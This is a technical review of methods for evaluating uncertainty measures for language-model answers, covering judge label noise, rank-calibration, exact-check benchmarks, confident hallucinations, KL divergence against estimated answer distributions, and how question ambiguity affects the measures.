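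Averaging the judges' AUROC values also does not remove the shrinkage towards 0.5. Suppose three judges each reverse 10% of the labels independently, and correct and incorrect answers are equally common. If the true AUROC is 0.80, each judge's labels give 0.74, so the average is also 0.74. A majority vote on each answer would be wrong only 2.8% of the time and would give 0.78. Either method can be used to rank uncertainty measures, but the vote gives an AUROC closer to the true value when the judges' errors are independent.

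Disagreement between judges can reveal faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement and found obvious problems in the answer key for most of them. One question asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", without saying which year. Another asks what kodkods and caracals are types of, and its key accepts only "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged "wild cat". The tester has to remove these questions because no judge can repair a faulty key.

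### Correctness as a matter of degree

AUROC requires labels of 0 or 1, so a tester with graded marks has to choose a threshold. The MCQA-Eval experiments showed how much that choice can alter a ranking of uncertainty measures. Rank-calibration, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no threshold. A measure is rank-calibrated if average correctness falls whenever U rises. The marks can be expected accuracies, word-overlap scores or a judge's ratings on any scale.

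To compute the error, the tester sorts the questions by U, divides them into groups of equal size and finds the average mark in each. For every group, the share of groups with an equal or lower U should match the share with an equal or higher average mark. The rank-calibration error is the average difference between these two shares. Suppose five groups, from lowest to highest U, have these average marks:

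| Group | Average mark | Share with equal or lower U | Share with equal or higher mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The error is 0.4/5, or 0.08. Reversing the order of the marks completely would give 0.48 with five groups and approach 0.5 with many.

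Random errors do less harm here than they do to AUROC. Reversing a random 10% of binary labels changes a group's average from a to 0.1 + 0.8a, so the groups stay in the same order if they are large enough. Errors related to length still distort the result because they change some groups' averages more than others.

However, rank-calibration error ignores how far apart the groups are. Average marks of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 give an error of 0, and so do 1, 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0. If each mark is the share of correct answers in its group and U has a single value within each group, the AUROC is 0.52 for the first set and 0.96 for the second. A low rank-calibration error therefore shows that average marks tend to fall as U rises, but not that U separates reliable questions from unreliable ones. AUARC does reflect the size of the differences.

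### Tasks with exact checks

For some tasks, a program can decide whether an answer is right. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where a model completes Python code that must pass every unit test, and COLLIE, where a model writes text that must satisfy stated constraints. Neither benchmark requires a judge or a threshold. The tester still has to assume that the checks cover everything the task requires, since unit tests can miss a bug.

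These tasks differ from short questions in ways that affect U. Two correct programs can take different approaches, and two texts can meet the same constraints while being about different things. A wide spread of meanings therefore doesn't indicate error, which puts measures such as semantic entropy at a disadvantage. The tasks were also much harder for the models, whose accuracy was 7% to 35% on BigCodeBench and 14% to 49% on COLLIE, compared with 54% to 96% on the question-answering sets. If the ranking changes, the cause may be the cleaner labels, the longer outputs, the variety of valid outputs or the difficulty.

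Exact checks can also test the judges. On COLLIE, most judges ranked the uncertainty measures differently from the exact checker. Only the largest judges, given a prompt adapted to the task, produced a related ranking. Under the standard prompt, judges check whether an answer means the same as the reference, which is the wrong test when many different texts are valid.

To summarise their results, Ielanskyi and colleagues used the Elo rating system from chess. They treated each combination of model and data set as a game between two measures, won by the one with the better score. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated measure wins. The system can combine incomplete results, but it counts a win by 0.001 as much as a win by 0.1.

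No measure was best everywhere. EigenScore, which measures how spread out the samples are in the model's internal representation, did well on code, as did the likelihood of the greedily chosen answer. P(True) did not stand out on any task. Simple measures were often competitive, especially outside question answering. All the measures did poorly with base models, so a tester should report results for base and instruction-tuned models separately.

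### Unanswerable questions and scrambled inputs

Some tests avoid marking answers. One mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones and checks whether U is higher for the unanswerable ones. Ielanskyi and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from Known-Unknowns, whose questions have unknown or disputed answers, and from SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage provided does not answer. They treat both sets as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, and found no other suitable sets.

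The test assumes that a model should be more uncertain when it has no answer. This is reasonable if the model guesses, because its guesses will probably vary. But a well-behaved model may reply every time that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Its replies then agree, U is low, and the test counts this as a failure even though the reply is right. The label "out-of-distribution" is also imprecise. An unanswerable question about an ordinary passage may closely resemble the model's training data, and a controversial question may have several defensible answers, which raises U for a different reason.

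In the other test, Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the words in the CoQA and SQuAD passages. For each question, they computed the correlation between U and the degree of shuffling, then averaged the correlations over the questions. Because each question is compared only with itself, a measure can't succeed just by giving higher values to harder questions.

This test assumes that scrambling a passage makes the model less reliable, which may not be true for every question. If the passage is about a bakery, the bakery's name may still be easy to find after the other words are scrambled. A score can also do well on this test by reacting to disorder, even if it can't detect ordinary mistakes.

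The ranking on scrambled passages differed from those on the other tasks. Correcting for length helped both perplexity and semantic entropy, although it hurt in nearly every other setting. Answer length alone was also a very strong predictor. Ielanskyi and colleagues leave the cause open. Scrambling may change how much the model writes, in which case measures sensitive to length would do well without detecting doubt about the answer. Marking the answers at each level of scrambling would show whether accuracy falls as U rises.

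### Answers that are consistently wrong

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), who include Xiaoou Liu and Hua Wei of MCQA-Eval, make a more basic criticism in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that mainstream uncertainty estimation is only unsupervised clustering. In their view, semantic entropy and the graph-based measures only sort answers into groups, which shows how well the answers agree but not whether they are true. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, these measures give it the same low uncertainty as if it had always said Canberra. They call such errors "confident hallucinations" and warn that the measures may create a false sense of safety.

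This is true of measures of spread by definition. Lin and colleagues already acknowledged that their methods may miss factual errors that come from the training text. The argument is weaker for P(True), which Chen and colleagues also count as clustering because the model's internal states separate answers with a high P(True) from those with a low one. That separation doesn't make P(True) a measure of agreement, since a model can give a low P(True) to an answer it repeats every time.

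One reply is that uncertainty concerns what a model believes, not what is true. Chen and colleagues respond that users need protection from errors, and that researchers already judge these measures against the truth. The second point also supports a better reply, because it means that consistent errors already count against a measure. An AUROC well above 0.5 on unbiased labels is evidence that agreement among answers helps predict correctness, though agreement cannot guarantee it. Measures of spread can thus help find the errors a model makes when it has no settled answer.

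An uncertainty measure can have a good AUROC and still miss wrong answers that the model repeats consistently. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 it gives the same correct answer every time, on 10 it gives the same wrong answer every time, and on 30 its answers vary and are all wrong. The AUROC of the entropy is 0.875, but a system that accepts only the questions with zero entropy will give 70 answers, of which 10, or 14%, are wrong. No stricter threshold can remove these errors, because they have the same entropy as the correct answers. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how many errors a score detects while raising few false alarms. In this example, entropy detects 30 of the 40 errors without any false alarms, but catching the other 10 would require flagging all 60 correct answers too.

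The tester can therefore report the error rate among the questions with the lowest U alongside the AUROC. A safety test also needs questions on which a model is most likely to be wrong in the same way every time, such as those in TruthfulQA, a set designed to make models repeat popular falsehoods. Ielanskyi and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA but left it out of their ratings because they were unsure what kind of uncertainty its errors reflect, which is defensible when the aim is to rank measures of spread.

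## Scoring uncertainty against known answer distributions

Marking answers as right or wrong shows whether U predicts errors, but it can't show whether the spread itself is right. If a question has two valid answers, a model that always gives the first gets the same marks as a model that alternates between them. To tell these models apart, the tester needs a known answer distribution, which gives a probability for each valid answer. Below, p* stands for these reference probabilities and q for the model's predictive distribution, with answers grouped by meaning. The test has four steps:

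1. Collect questions whose valid answers have known or estimated probabilities p*.
2. Sample answers from the model, match them by meaning to the listed answers, and estimate q from them.
3. Compute how far q is from p* for each question.
4. Check whether U is higher on the questions where this distance is larger.

### The cross-entropy identity

The cross-entropy H(p*, q) is the sum of −p* ln q over the answers. It is high when q gives little probability to answers that p* makes common. It splits exactly into two parts:

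H(p*, q) = H(p*) + KL(p* || q)

The first part, H(p*), is the entropy of the valid answers. It measures the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself and which no model can reduce. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p* ln(p*/q). It measures the model's error, is 0 only when q equals p*, and serves here as the epistemic uncertainty.

With two possible answers, the entropy of q and the model's error can move in opposite directions:

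| Valid answers, p* | Model, q | Entropy of q | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both, (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.830 |
| First only, (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| First only, (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.051 |
| First only, (1, 0) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.199 | 2.996 |

When both answers are valid, the model with lower entropy is worse because it assigns little probability to one of them. When only the first is valid, the lower-entropy model, which favours that answer, has the smaller error. The last model also has an entropy of 0.199, but its error is by far the largest because it is confident in the wrong answer.

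If a question has only one valid answer, KL equals −ln q, where q is the model's probability for that answer and also its expected accuracy. Ranking questions from lowest to highest KL then gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected accuracy. The direct test therefore adds information beyond a correctness test only when a question has several valid answers.

For step 4, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) uses concordance, the share of question pairs in which the question with the higher U also has the higher KL. Concordance has the same scale as AUROC but needs no threshold to divide questions into certain and uncertain ones. If the first two rows of the table were two questions put to one model, entropy would have a concordance of 0. For the third and fourth rows, it would be 1. A question set that mixes both kinds of pair can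 score near 0.5, so a chance-level result may obscure two strong relationships that cancel out.

### Estimating the probabilities

This test's predecessor, *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), had lists of valid answers but no probabilities for them. It contains 2,042 questions that need several answers: 642 on world knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on commonsense. One asks for the judges in the first season of a television talent show. Models had to list all the answers, and the main measure of correctness was the share of the model's answers that were right.

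Yang and colleagues compared five scores: three based on the probabilities of each answer's first token, one on the confidence the model stated, and one on agreement among five responses. For Qwen1.5-7B, the AUROC of first-token entropy on world-knowledge questions fell from 0.718 when questions had a single answer to 0.644 when they had several. For Mistral 7B, it fell only from 0.690 to 0.687. Yang and colleagues concluded that entropy and agreement remain useful when a question has several answers. But a complete list of answers does not show how the model would divide its probability among them if it could give only one.

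Tomov and colleagues added the missing probabilities to questions from MAQA and from AmbigQA, an older set of questions that often have more than one reading. They call the results MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). They assumed that an answer's probability corresponds to how often the fact appears in text, and estimated it as follows:

1. A language model rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and extracted a keyword from it.
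2. A search of English Wikipedia, divided into about 65 million short passages, found those that contained both the keyword and a valid answer.
3. A second model checked whether each passage really stated the fact. A passage that names Steve Jobs as head of Apple, for example, does not say that he founded it.
4. The researchers divided the count for each answer by the total for the question, and discarded questions in which any answer had a count of zero.

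For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 and an entropy of about 1.1. A question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen* had 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The average entropy was 1.11 in MAQA* and 0.64 in AmbigQA*.

### The fall towards chance

Tomov and colleagues tested seven scores on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. TriviaQA stood for questions without ambiguity. These are the concordance values for the base version of Gemma:

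| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Improbability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

SAR is an entropy-like score that gives more weight to relevant words and to answers that resemble the others. Iterative prompting measures how much the model's answer changes after the prompt suggests another one, and is intended for questions with several valid answers. The two probes were trained to predict KL from the model's internal activations before it began to answer. The last score is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model.

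Across all six models, concordance ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA*, and from 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA*. Tomov and colleagues describe performance under ambiguity as close to random, which is fair for MAQA* but too strong for AmbigQA*. When they split questions at a KL of ln 1.5 (0.41), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.95 on TriviaQA, 0.78 on AmbigQA*, and 0.54 on MAQA*. They attribute the better result on AmbigQA* than on MAQA* to AmbigQA*'s many questions with almost no ambiguity.

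Concordance also falls within the new question sets as the entropy H(p*) rises, and many of the scores do worse than chance on the most ambiguous questions. This is the same reversal as in the two-answer table. When many answers are valid, low entropy often means that the model underweights some of them. A tester should therefore report concordance separately for different levels of H(p*), since a single average can hide the reversal.

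Uncertainty measures performed worse with larger models on MAQA*. The concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 with the smallest base Gemma model (1 billion parameters) to 0.52 with the largest (27 billion), although on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the answers and guesses widely, so high entropy and high error occur together, while a larger model more often has high entropy because it knows several answers.

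### What the theory proves

The paper also explains why entropy works when only one answer is valid. Its first theorem states that high entropy means a large error. For example, if there are four possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.0, no answer, including the correct one, can have a probability above 0.668. The KL divergence is therefore at least −ln 0.668, or 0.40.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because the model may be confidently wrong. The second theorem therefore uses the model's average error. Suppose the average KL over all questions is 0.3 and 80% of the questions have an entropy of at most 0.199, so that one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. A wrong answer at this confidence has a KL of at least −ln 0.05, or 2.996, so too many of them would push the average above 0.3. Therefore, at least 1 − 0.3/(2.996 × 0.8), or 87%, of the low-entropy questions have a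 KL of at most 0.051. With an average KL of 1.5, the guarantee drops to 37%. Low entropy is thus good evidence of a correct answer only if the model is already accurate on the question set.

Both arguments fail when a question has several valid answers. A third result shows that no formula based only on the model's distribution q can recover the error for every possible true distribution p*. Suppose a model's answers to a question split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If these are also the true probabilities, the KL divergence is 0. If only the third answer is valid, the divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. Any score computed from q alone is the same in both cases, because q is the same.

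The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't by itself imply a concordance near 0.5, because concordance depends on the questions in the set. Tomov and colleagues note that the error would be computable if the tester knew, for example, that all valid answers were always equally likely. But the amount of ambiguity is unknown and varies. The theorem also leaves open whether a score that uses more than q, such as the wording of the question or the model's activations, could do better, so the evidence against the probes is experimental.

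Combining several models doesn't remove the problem. If three models each always give the same answer, but each model's answer differs from the other two, their disagreement is as high as it can be. Yet if all three answers are valid and equally likely, the average of the models' distributions equals p*.

### Errors in p* and in the grouping

Part of the fall towards chance could come from errors in the reference probabilities, some of which are due to limited counts. If the passages were independent, the standard error would be about 0.05 for heat's share of the 88 fire triangle passages and about 0.03 for Elsa's share of the 279 *Frozen* passages.

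Tomov and colleagues repeated the estimates with two much larger text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, using different search methods. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) between the resulting distributions was 0.05 to 0.10. A divergence of 0.05 is about the difference between an 80–20 split and an even one, so some of the estimates clearly disagree. Most questions fall below the average, however, and Tomov and colleagues call the differences negligible in most cases.

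The main finding holds across all three corpora. On MAQA*, semantic entropy had a concordance of 0.55 using Wikipedia, 0.55 using RedPajama and 0.53 using the Pile. On AmbigQA*, the values were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60, respectively. When the researchers treated p* itself as uncertain, the values fell, reaching 0.50 on MAQA* and 0.56 on AmbigQA* under the loosest assumption.

These checks show how accurately the counts measure frequency in text, but not whether frequency is the right standard. Elsa and Anna are equally correct, and a model that names each half the time has a KL of about 0.06 only because Wikipedia mentions Elsa more. Tomov and colleagues open their paper with a question about medication for type 2 diabetes, but the number of passages that mention a drug is a poor guide to how often it is the right treatment. They argue that an ideal model would converge to the frequencies in its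 training text, and show that models have a lower KL on questions whose answers occur more often. They concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as the training data grow.

Matching answers by meaning introduces further errors. The paper's example has reference probabilities of 0.3 for heat, 0.34 for fuel and 0.36 for oxygen, and a model that answers "It's Heat" with probability 0.4, "Carbon" with 0.2 and "Oxygen" with 0.4. The model never answers "Fuel", and a probability of 0 would make KL infinite, so the researchers give every missing answer 0.01. KL is then about 1.07, but it would be 1.86 if they used 0.001. With 0.01, it would be 2.18 if the classifier failed to match "It's Heat" to "Heat".

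Some answers may also be missing from the samples by chance. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.05, there is a 21% chance that it won't appear in 30 samples, the number used here. A tester can draw more samples or compute the likelihood of each listed answer directly, as in option injection, although the direct computation misses other wordings.

The printed formula for q may also count probability twice, because it weights every sampled answer by its probability, although probable answers already appear more often among the samples. If the code follows the formula without first removing duplicates, a model that generates Elsa with probability 0.67 and Anna with 0.33, always in the same words, would appear to have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and a perfect match with p* would look like an error. Estimating q from each answer's share of the samples avoids this.

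Some grouping errors would make semantic entropy look better than it is. If the classifier wrongly splits one valid answer into two groups, the entropy of q rises, and so does KL, because only one of the groups counts towards the listed answer. This type of error therefore can't be the cause of the low concordance on MAQA*.

### When one valid answer is enough

A more basic objection is that q need not match p*. The prompts in the experiment call for one answer, and it is reasonable for a model prompted for its best answer to concentrate probability on that answer. The position paper *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) separates three distributions that researchers often treat as one: how a text is likely to continue, what a model should respond, and how probable events are in the world.

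Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model has to predict the next toss. A model that always answers "heads" is right 60% of the time. A model that randomly answers "heads" in 60% of cases and "tails" in 40% is right only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. The first model is more accurate, but its entropy is 0 while the coin's is 0.673 nats. The KL divergence of the coin's distribution from that model's is infinite, because the model gives tails zero probability.

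The coin argument doesn't apply directly to MAQA*, because all the listed answers to its questions are correct at once. If the task is to name one component of the fire triangle, a model that always answers "heat" is as accurate as one that spreads its answers across heat, fuel and oxygen. Every distribution over the valid answers is equally accurate, and p* is only one of them.

The tester can separate the two kinds of error that KL combines. Let v be the total probability that q gives to valid answers, which is the expected accuracy, and let q_v be q rescaled to the valid answers alone. Then

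KL(p* || q) = −ln v + KL(p* || q_v)

The first part measures how often the model is wrong, and the second how unevenly it treats the valid answers. For the fire triangle, with p* of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, three models compare as follows:

| Model's answers | Entropy of q | Expected accuracy | −ln v | Imbalance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat 0.98, fuel 0.01, oxygen 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
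| Heat, fuel and oxygen 0.2 each, carbon 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| Same as p* | 1.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that is always right but repeats itself has a much higher KL than the model that is wrong 40% of the time. Calling the first model's 1.91 a lack of knowledge would be misleading, since a model that knows all three components may prefer to name heat. Entropy ranks the first two models correctly by expected accuracy but not by KL.

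Tomov and colleagues do not report the two parts of KL separately, so it is unclear how much of the fall towards chance comes from imbalance among valid answers. Their results for different model sizes suggest that imbalance could account for much of it. For a small model that often fails to produce any valid answer, −ln v varies widely between questions, and entropy can track it. For a large model that usually gives a valid answer, KL consists mostly of imbalance. Computing v requires only the list of valid answers, so a tester can report concordance with v on the same questions without estimating p*.

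Tomov and colleagues' argument that an ideal model matches its training text applies best to base models, which are trained to reproduce the frequencies of text. But even the base models' prompt contained four sample questions that each ask for one answer, and Wagner and Abend regard such examples as a request for a response. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to give good responses. Tomov and colleagues found that these models had zero entropy on most questions, even ambiguous ones, and a considerably higher average KL than base models. They call this collapse undesirable, but Wagner and Abend argue that it may be optimal for a model whose task is to predict.

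The right view depends on the use. A system that simulates the answers of a population, proposes different ideas or makes random choices should match a given distribution, so KL is an appropriate error measure for it. A question-answering system that needs one valid answer should not lose marks for always giving the same one. Wagner and Abend propose asking the model to write out the probabilities instead of reading them from q, but they admit that current models often do this poorly.

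### Ambiguity when correctness is the target

Two other studies kept correctness as the target and varied the ambiguity, so the objection about matching p* does not apply to them. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 question triplets from MAQA. The first question in each triplet has a single answer, the second accepts any one of several, and the third lacks information needed to answer it. For example, one question of the second type asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. GPT-5 rewrote the questions and human annotators checked them.

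They ran 16 measures on five models, among them GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The 16 include both uncertainty and confidence measures. The metric is the prediction–rejection ratio, which rescales AUARC so that a random order gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The earlier example of four answers, with an AUARC of 0.67, would have a ratio of 0.57. Goloburda and colleagues stop the accuracy-rejection curve once the system has rejected 75% of the answers. These are some of the averages over the five models:

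| Measure | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus underspecified | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

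Every measure did worse when questions had several valid answers, but all still did much better than a random ordering. Ambiguity therefore weakens the link between spread and error but does not remove it, at least when any valid answer counts as correct. Semantic density, which rates an answer by how close it is in meaning to the other samples, ranks first when questions have one valid answer but falls below semantic entropy and sequence likelihood when they have several. With 539 questions, gaps such as 0.429 versus 0.417 may be due to chance.

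The two kinds of ambiguity distort uncertainty scores in opposite directions. Scores rise when a question has several valid answers, because the model can spread its probability among them. If it divides its probability equally among three correct answers, each has a probability of 0.33, so a correct answer scores as less certain under sequence likelihood than a wrong guess with a probability of 0.5. Underspecified questions tend to have lower uncertainty than questions the model gets wrong, because the model consistently answers one interpretation of the question.

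Goloburda and colleagues marked a response to an underspecified question as correct only if the model asked for clarification. The models almost never did this, and they were not encouraged to, so the marking rule made nearly all these responses wrong. The result for these questions therefore mainly shows whether a score detects missing information. That is useful for a system that can ask the user a question, but it differs from predicting which factual answers are false.

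Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, investigated whether knowing that a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors. They trained a small network to predict errors from uncertainty scores, then compared it with a version that uses separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The ambiguity label came either from the data set or from a trained classifier. For the model Qwen3-14B, the prediction–rejection ratios were:

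| Scores used | Question set | No ambiguity label | Label from the data | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Iterative prompting | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

The classifier's predicted label often helps more than the dataset label it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, but that can't easily explain the result for iterative prompting on TriviaQA. There, the dataset label gives no improvement and the predicted label nearly triples the ratio, although the classifier identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only about 0.62. A more likely explanation is that the classifier's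 output contains other information about errors, since the paper proposes features for the classifier that a single uncertainty score lacks. The gain was small when the error predictor already had all six scores.

The labels from the data are therefore the cleaner evidence, and they show a modest benefit for semantic entropy. They are less reliable on TriviaQA, where a language model assigned them. The paper says that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but its accuracy figures for ambiguous, unambiguous and all questions imply that nearly half of the validation questions were labeled ambiguous. If even 16% are ambiguous, the comparison by Tomov and colleagues is wrong to assume that TriviaQA has no ambiguity. The study's largest gains, on 100 yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, are partly a result of the scoring. Both answers counted as correct whenever a question was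 ambiguous, so any answer to a question labeled ambiguous was scored as correct.

### Exact probabilities from simulated worlds

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds, so the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. A model reads a short memo and judges whether a journal will accept a paper, whether a company will default, or whether an AI system has leaked a secret. A fixed rule determines each outcome from a set of factors, but the memo leaves some of them out. The exact probability of a positive outcome is the total probability of all hidden states that fit the memo and lead to that outcome, divided by the total probability of all hidden states that fit the memo.

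In the leak scenario, the secret is one of 26 letters. In half of all cases, the system writes it into a fixed position of a file name that otherwise consists of random letters. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to eight letters and the letter at that position is one of them. This letter would appear there with probability 1/8 if there was a leak, and with probability 1/26 if there wasn't. The probability of a leak is therefore (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34, or 0.765. Fixed templates turn the facts into text, so the wording doesn't add or remove information.

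Knowing the exact probabilities lets a tester split a model's expected log loss, or cross-entropy, into the entropy of the outcome and the model's error. For example, one memo describes a paper with an acceptance probability of 0.860. A model that reports 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.475, of which 0.405 is entropy and 0.070 is error. With real data, the tester sees only whether the journal accepted each paper. Averaging over many papers estimates the total loss but not how much comes from each part.

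Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, half of them built specifically for decisions. Each model received 25 memos with known outcomes as examples, then judged 300 new cases per world. They repeated this three times with different random seeds. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. More examples did not always help. In peer review, as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50, the average KL of the decision model Jev fell from 0.248 to 0.203, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411.

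The benchmark does not test an uncertainty measure for free answers, because the outcomes are binary and the models report a probability instead of generating answers whose spread could be measured. Wagner and Abend recommend this approach. It avoids their objection because a model that has to predict the decision on the paper above should predict "accept" every time, but it can still report a probability of 0.860. The entropy of the reported probability would be a U, but an incomplete one, because reporting 0.14 instead of 0.86 gives exactly the right entropy even though the KL is 1.31.

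The exact probabilities are correct for someone who knows how the simulated world works, but the models had to infer its rules from a few examples. A large KL divergence may therefore mean that a model failed to learn the rules, not that it misjudged its own uncertainty. As Dai and colleagues point out, KL divergence does detect a model that is calibrated but uninformative, such as one that reports the overall acceptance rate of 0.241 for every paper.

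The same construction could produce questions with more than two outcomes, which would bring the test closer to free-form answers. The tester would then have to choose whether to ask the model to predict an outcome, which rewards concentrating probability on the most likely one, or to simulate an outcome, which requires matching p*.

### Interpretations instead of answers

Some questions have several valid answers because readers can understand the question in different ways. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a measure of this ambiguity should not involve answers at all. Their method has a language model write clarified versions of the question and computes the semantic entropy of these versions instead of the answers. For "When did the series The Office end?", the versions might form one group about the British series and another about the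 American one.

An alternative is to answer every clarified version of a question and measure how much the answers vary. If each reading has its own definite answer, the answers add no information beyond the readings. They can also mislead. If a question could refer to either of two series, a model that knows only one may give the same year for both, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer differently when only the wording of the clarification changes, which makes the question seem more ambiguous than it is.

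Their method averaged an AUROC of 0.633 across three benchmarks for detecting ambiguous inputs, which covered text questions, questions about images and database queries. Answer-based methods reached 0.609 and used 4 to 26 times as many output tokens. The improvement is small, and 0.633 is too low for the method to serve as a reference for judging other measures.

Ambiguity of interpretation, used as a target, covers only part of the spread in p*. Nahum and colleagues exclude questions that are clear but have several valid answers. The fire triangle question has one reading, so its entropy over interpretations is 0, but its valid answers have an entropy of 1.1. Conversely, "What is the tallest building in the world?" can refer to height measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire. If both readings lead to the same building, the entropy over interpretations is positive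 but the entropy of the answers is 0.

Interpretations are a better target for a system that has to decide whether to ask the user what a question means, but scoring against them doesn't test whether the model knows the answer under any of the readings. To test that, the tester can write the intended reading into the question, as Goloburda and colleagues did when they turned multi-answer questions into single-answer ones, and mark the model's answers as usual. This doesn't work for the fire triangle, which has three answers that no clarification can reduce to one without changing the question. In that case, the tester needs a full list of valid answers, and needs their probabilities only if the system is supposed to reproduce them.
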